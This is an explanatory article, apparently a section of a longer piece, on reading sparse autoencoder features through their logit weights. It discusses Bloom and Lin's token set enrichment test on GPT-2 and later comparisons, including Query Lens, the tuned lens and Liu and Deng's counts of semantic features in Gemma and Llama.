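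Feature 2896 was one of the features that favoured boys' names. Bloom and Lin gave it the heading "A Patriarchy Feature?", but found that it does not seem to promote names as such. The 300 boys' names were not its most promoted tokens. Other tokens with high weights included titles such as "Mr" and less common boys' names. The ten tokens with the lowest weights were strongly associated with women, which is unusual. Bloom and Lin concluded from the top activations and some prompts of their own that the feature often fires on punctuation after a male pronoun such as "he" or "his".

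Boys' names do rank higher than most tokens for feature 2896, as their score indicates, but they rank there as part of a broader contrast between male and female terms. The running sum is not very sensitive to tokens ranked above the set. If 5,000 other tokens ranked above all 300 names, and the names came next, the sum would fall to −0.1 and then rise to 0.9. A feature can therefore score very highly for a set while promoting thousands of other tokens more. Bloom notes that feature 2896 may also suppress words related to women. Its score for boys' names would not have revealed this, and neither would the shape of its distribution, which lacks the negative skew that would have marked it as a suppression feature.

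The top tokens for feature 18206, the example from the other side of the plot, did match the set. Many promoted tokens in the histogram were outside the set, but they were mostly girls' names too, such as " Nicole", " Louise" and "Lynn", which are not among the 300 most common. The enrichment score might have been higher with a more complete list.

The texts on which feature 18206 fires complicate this result. It often fires on female names, and especially strongly on the second token of a name that GPT-2 splits in two. For example, GPT-2 splits "Carole" into " Car" and "ole", and the feature fires on "ole". It does not fire on "ole" by itself, but it fires on " Carol", which is a single token. The feature thus seems to indicate that the model has just processed a girl's name, including one it had to combine from separate tokens.

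If so, the high logit weights may not mean that the model is predicting a girl's name next. Right after "Carole", another first name would usually be an odd prediction. GPT-2 ties its input and output embeddings, so a direction that represents the name just read will also score highly for girls' names as output. Bloom suspects something like this but says it is unclear exactly what is happening. TSEA uses only the logit weights, so it would give the same score whether the feature predicts a girl's name or represents the one just read. Even with a perfect list of girls' names, telling these apart requires an experiment on the running model.

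### Better sets and cheaper explanations

Bloom and Lin say the key limitation is that researchers must know the sets in advance. The test will miss a feature that promotes a group of tokens nobody has thought of, however clear the pattern is. They suggest two ways to build larger libraries of sets. One is to use the SAE for the residual stream before the first layer, where some features already correspond to groups of tokens, such as different kinds of number. The other is to have a language model read the tokens that features promote and describe what they have in common. They add that researchers could also apply the test to features instead of tokens, because it needs only a ranking and a set, if they knew which groups of features were meaningful.

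Bloom and Lin describe TSEA as a kind of reverse probing. In ordinary probing, a researcher starts with labelled examples and trains a classifier to predict the label from the model's activations. An SAE provides thousands of classifiers without labels, and TSEA searches for a label that fits each one. Automated explanation by a language model has the same purpose and does not need a list of possible answers. Bloom expected TSEA to be cheaper even with many sets, but he did not know what it would cost at scale and did not consider it a complete replacement. The enrichment results could also serve as extra evidence for the language model that writes the explanation.

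The price of automated explanation has since fallen sharply. The research group EleutherAI estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with the model Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. At those rates, explaining all 24,576 features of the layer 8 SAE would cost about $21 or $139, down from about $3,300. Cost is therefore a much weaker reason to use TSEA than it was in March 2024, but TSEA still has the advantage of using the logit weights, which Neuronpedia's explanations don't use.

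Bloom and Lin recommend that anyone using the test estimate the false discovery rate and show the significant results next to each dashboard. But Bloom was not keen on "working very hard to get very significant results" with TSEA, and thought researchers should look directly at the kinds of messiness the five features had exposed.

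## What readers and later experiments made of the method

Bloom and Lin's post drew little public discussion, receiving 71 points and two comments on LessWrong. Its classes of feature came up again in October 2024, in the comments on mwatkins's *Exploring SAE features in LLMs with definition trees and token lists* (2024). That post presented a tool for interpreting four SAEs that Bloom had trained on Google's model Gemma-2B.

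One part of the tool, closely related to the logit lens, ranks tokens by the angle between their embeddings and a feature's direction. On its own, this ranking puts mostly the same hundred tokens at the top for every feature, because those tokens lie near the average of all the embeddings. The tool therefore divides each token's distance from the feature by its distance from the average, which moves these tokens down. The lists worked best for features that fire on a particular word or string of letters, such as "de". For a feature that fires on years, the lists often contained words like "years" and "decades" but no numbers. A commenter, eggsyntax, was not surprised, because "94" is a year only in some contexts and the tokens are listed without context.

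mwatkins commented that "we should be thinking in terms of taxonomisation of features", because some features are specific to certain tokens and others depend on context. eggsyntax replied that Bloom and Lin had already done interesting work on this, citing their partition, suppression and prediction features. These categories only loosely match the suggestion, since mwatkins wanted to sort features by what makes them fire, whereas Bloom and Lin sorted them by what they promote. eggsyntax already knew the work, as Bloom thanks Egg Syntax for feedback in the acknowledgements of *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*.

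The two commenters also discussed whether to use a feature's encoder or decoder direction. mwatkins had tried both and found that they usually worked equally well once the settings were adjusted. Later experiments found a large difference between the two directions.

### Adding the responses of later layers

Bloom and Lin asked how misleading a feature's direct effect might be relative to its total effect, and suggested that someone try to break their method. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, cite the post as an example of the plain projection and measure how much that projection misses.

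Their method estimates how the layers after the SAE respond to a feature. Each layer has two blocks, attention and feed-forward, whose outputs depend on what they read from the residual stream. For a small change in the stream, the change in a block's output is approximately linear, so a matrix *J*, called the block's Jacobian, can describe it. If a feature adds the vector **v** to the stream, the stream after the next block has changed by **v** + *J***v**, or (*I* + *J*)**v**, where *I* is the identity matrix. After two blocks, the change is

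(*I* + *J*₂)(*I* + *J*₁)**v** = **v** + *J*₁**v** + *J*₂**v** + *J*₂*J*₁**v**

The logit lens keeps only the term **v**, the feature's own contribution. The terms *J*₁**v** and *J*₂**v** are the two blocks' responses to the feature, and *J*₂*J*₁**v** is the second block's response to the first block's response. Query Lens multiplies the factors for all the remaining blocks and then applies the unembedding.

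The toy feature from the first section, whose direction was (0.6, 0, 0.8), shows how much this can matter. Suppose one later layer adds (0, 2, 0) to the stream for each unit of the feature.

| Token | Direct effect | Effect of the later layer's response | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| " mean" | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| " variance" | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| " the" | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| " banana" | −1 | 4 | 3 |

The logit lens puts " mean" first and " variance" second. In total, the feature promotes " the" most and lowers " variance".

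Lee and colleagues' method is more accurate, but it requires running the model on a reference text, because a block's Jacobian depends on what is in the residual stream. The result therefore depends on that text as well as the weights, unlike Bloom and Lin's logit weight distribution, which depends only on the weights. It is also a linear approximation, which may fail when a feature fires strongly.

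A second version of Query Lens uses a feature's encoder direction to find inputs that activate the feature. It carries that direction backwards through the earlier blocks to the token embeddings. It then ranks each token by how closely substituting it for the current input token would match the change that most increases the feature's activation.

### Predicting what steering does

Lee and colleagues tested both versions on four language models. For GPT-2 small, they used an SAE from OpenAI with about 32,000 features, not one of Bloom's. They picked 100 features at random from each layer, and each method produced a list of 25 tokens for each feature.

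The output score measures how well such a list predicts the effect of steering, which holds a feature at a chosen activation while the model runs. The researchers steered the model at several strengths on 100 neutral openings, such as "Findings show that". They recorded how far each token rose in the model's ranking of possible next tokens and took the 25 that rose most on average. The output score is the share of these tokens that also appear in the method's list. Steering shows a feature's total effect, including its effect through later layers.

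To calculate the input score, they collected at least 20 sentences on which the feature fires and took the token with the highest activation from each. The score is the share of those tokens that appear in the list. The table gives the averages for GPT-2 small.

| Method | Output score | Input score |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, decoder direction | 12.6% | 11.7% |
| Logit lens, encoder direction | 4.3% | 7.8% |
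| Tuned lens | 12.0% | 8.2% |
| Query Lens, decoder direction | 15.2% | 26.4% |
| Query Lens, encoder direction | 2.0% | 39.3% |

The plain projection that Bloom and Lin used finds about 3 of the 25 tokens that steering promotes most, and Query Lens finds nearly 4. A random list would contain about 0.01 on average, so the logit weights carry information about a feature's total effect. But most tokens in a typical logit-weight list are not among those that rise most when the feature is active.

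The 87% figure doesn't measure how much of a feature's effect is indirect, because the output score ranks tokens by how many places they climb, and a token already near the top has little room to climb. Even a method that predicted every change in the logits perfectly would miss some of the 25. Query Lens includes the later layers' responses, at least approximately, and still misses about 85% of the tokens.

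Query Lens also has a smaller advantage in some of the newer models. It raises the output score from 6.1% to 10.6% in Gemma 3 270M, but only from 7.8% to 9.3% in Gemma 3 1B and from 8.3% to 9.4% in Qwen 3 1.7B. The 95% confidence intervals of the two methods overlap in both larger models.

Output scores are lower for features in earlier layers, which have more blocks between them and the output. The relative advantage of Query Lens grows with that distance. The 12.6% for GPT-2 small is an average over all twelve layers. Bloom and Lin's SAE has only four layers after it, so the plain projection probably does somewhat better there than it does on average.

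### The tuned lens and direct interventions

Bloom and Lin had proposed a tuned-lens version of their technique. A tuned lens uses a trained map for each layer to convert the residual stream there into its likely form at the end of the model. It is meant to correct for the logit lens's assumption that the middle layers already use the final layer's coordinates. It did not help in Lee and colleagues' experiment, where its output score was slightly below that of the plain projection in all four models, although the differences were within the margin of error.

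The researchers blame a mismatch between training and use. The map is trained on whole residual stream vectors, which combine many active features, but is then applied to a single feature's direction, which has a different length and structure. In their formula for the tuned lens, the map multiplies its input by a matrix and then adds a constant vector. This constant may be a further problem, because it is the same for every feature in a layer and so pushes the same tokens up every feature's list. Someone interested only in the change that a feature causes could leave the constant out, so this result does not rule out a better tuned-lens version.

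Researchers can also measure a feature's effect by changing its activation on a text instead of projecting its weights. Lee and colleagues tried two such methods, which they credit to Templeton and colleagues (2024) and Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025). Setting the feature to zero and listing the tokens whose logits changed most gave an output score of only 5.7% in GPT-2 small, less than half that of the logit lens. Setting it to a fixed positive value, a method called Token Change, scored 13.6% with the activation at 1 and 12.7% at 10. In Gemma 3 270M the higher value scored better, with 9.7% at 10 and 5.9% at 1, so a researcher would have to find a suitable value for each model. The logit lens is a reasonable first estimate for the little compute it needs, and running the model does not necessarily improve on it.

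### What activates a feature

The differences are much larger on the input side. The encoder version of Query Lens lists 39.3% of the tokens on which features fire most strongly, compared with 11.7% for the plain decoder projection and 7.8% for the plain encoder projection. Switching to the encoder direction alone therefore does not explain the improvement. Query Lens also adds the effects of earlier layers and compares tokens by the change each would make as a replacement. The scores do not show how much each of these changes contributes.

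The lists Query Lens produces for the input have little in common with those it produces for the output. Its encoder version has the best input score and the worst output score in the table. These results support Bloom and Lin's practice of checking a feature's top activations as well as its logit weights.

Lee and colleagues also had the language model GPT-5-nano rate each list's coherence from 0 to 10. In GPT-2 small, the decoder lists averaged 4.9 with the logit lens and 6.0 with Query Lens. The encoder lists from Query Lens averaged only 4.0, yet they contain more than three times as many of the tokens that activate the feature as the logit lens lists do. A list that seems more meaningful on a dashboard is therefore not necessarily more accurate.

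The tokens a feature promotes can also improve its written explanation, which is usually based only on the feature's top activations. Lee and colleagues, citing Gur-Arieh and colleagues, write that such explanations often fail to capture what a feature causes the model to do, which makes them less reliable for steering. EleutherAI considers the tokens with the highest logit weights useful for making explanations more precise.

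### How many features promote a tight group of tokens

Bloom and Lin did not count how many features their approach can explain. Liu and Deng counted a related set of features in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They called a feature semantic if its projection onto the vocabulary concentrates on a coherent group of tokens. To find such features without having a human or a language model read every token list, they considered 23 measures and kept three that overlap only moderately.

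A feature has to pass three tests. The first is Levenshtein similarity, which is high when it takes few single-character edits to turn one of the top ten tokens into another, as with "http" and "https". The second is the cosine similarity of the top ten tokens' embeddings, which is high when the model represents the tokens as closely related. The third is the entropy of the top 100 tokens' scores, which is low when a few tokens score far higher than the rest. One feature that passes in Gemma 2 9B has "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled" among its top tokens. Another promotes "your" in several languages.

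On average across layers, 24% of features pass in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B. The rate is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. In Llama 3.1 8B it starts near zero and climbs to over 50% at the last layer.

These percentages depend on where Liu and Deng set their thresholds. They set each one at the median for a calibration layer two thirds of the way through the model, which they recommend as a rule of thumb. Bloom and Lin's layer 8 is at the same relative depth. Half of the features in the calibration layer therefore pass each test, but anywhere from 0% to 50% can pass all three, and 12.5% would if the measures were independent. A pass rate of 25% therefore doesn't mean that 25% of features are interpretable. The pattern across layers is more robust. It kept a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the original when Liu and Deng moved the thresholds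 anywhere between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

They also had Llama 3 70B judge 1,000 passing and 1,000 failing features from each layer they checked, without telling it which had passed. Its agreement with the three tests averaged a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, which corresponds to agreement on about 92% of features because the two groups were the same size. The tests seem to identify lists that look coherent to a reader.

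These tests are a poor way to count the classes of feature that Bloom and Lin described. The top ten tokens of partition feature 4467 are neither similar in spelling nor far above the rest, so a feature like this would probably fail, although its effect on the vocabulary is easy to state. Some prediction features could also fail, because girls' names have little spelling in common and a feature that promotes thousands of capitalised tokens spreads its effect widely. The pass rate mostly reflects features for one word or one narrow topic.

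### Removing a feature from the running model

Liu and Deng checked whether the projections predict real effects by removing features from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of 100 semantic features per tested layer, they ran the model on the prompt that activates the feature most strongly, set the feature to zero and measured the change in the logit of its top token. For comparison, they removed a feature that had failed the tests but was in the same layer, was active at the same position and made a contribution of matching size.

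Removing the semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median change in the logit was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the others. A change of 0.8 multiplies or divides a token's odds by about 2.2, and a change of 7.1 does so by about 1,200.

This result is compatible with the scores in Lee and colleagues' experiment, although it looks much more favourable to the logit lens. Liu and Deng chose features with tight groups of tokens, used the prompts on which those features fire most strongly and checked a single token. Lee and colleagues chose features at random, used neutral openings and checked 25 tokens. Together, the experiments suggest that a feature usually does affect the top token of a clear list, but that the rest of an average list is much less reliable. Liu and Deng compared the absolute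 size of the changes, so their percentages do not show that the effect was always in the predicted direction.

Neither result explains features whose token lists show no pattern. Bloom and Lin wondered whether such features serve as internal signals for later layers, and suggested projecting features onto the weights of attention heads. Liu and Deng do this for the layer right after the SAE. An attention head compares a query computed at one position with keys computed at other positions to determine how much it attends to each. Liu and Deng multiply a feature's decoder direction by the head's query and key matrices to estimate how the feature changes the queries and keys. They report that this effect is greatest in the middle layers, where the Gemma models have the fewest semantic features. A feature whose token list shows no pattern may still help determine which earlier words the model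 attends to.

### Tied and untied embeddings

Because GPT-2 ties its embeddings, it was unclear whether feature 18206 predicts a girl's name or represents one just read. Liu and Deng's comparison of Gemma 2, which also ties its embeddings, with Llama 3.1 8B, which does not, shows how this ambiguity can affect a whole set of features.

Liu and Deng applied their tests to two projections, the decoder direction with the output matrix and the encoder direction with the input matrix. In Llama, the share of features with a coherent group of input tokens is very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the model, while the share with a coherent group of output tokens rises steadily. Llama's features thus shift from mostly recognising tokens in early layers to mostly predicting them in late ones. In Gemma, both projections give a similar U-shaped curve, as expected when the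 input and output matrices are the same and most features have similar encoder and decoder directions.

The high rate of seemingly predictive features in Gemma's first layers may thus come largely from features that recognise the current token. If GPT-2 behaves the same way, this problem should be worst in its early layers and smaller at layer 8, though feature 18206 suggests it doesn't disappear. Gemma and Llama differ in many ways besides their embeddings, and Liu and Deng did not train otherwise identical models with and without tying. The comparison is consistent with Bloom's suspicion about the girls' names feature but can't confirm it.
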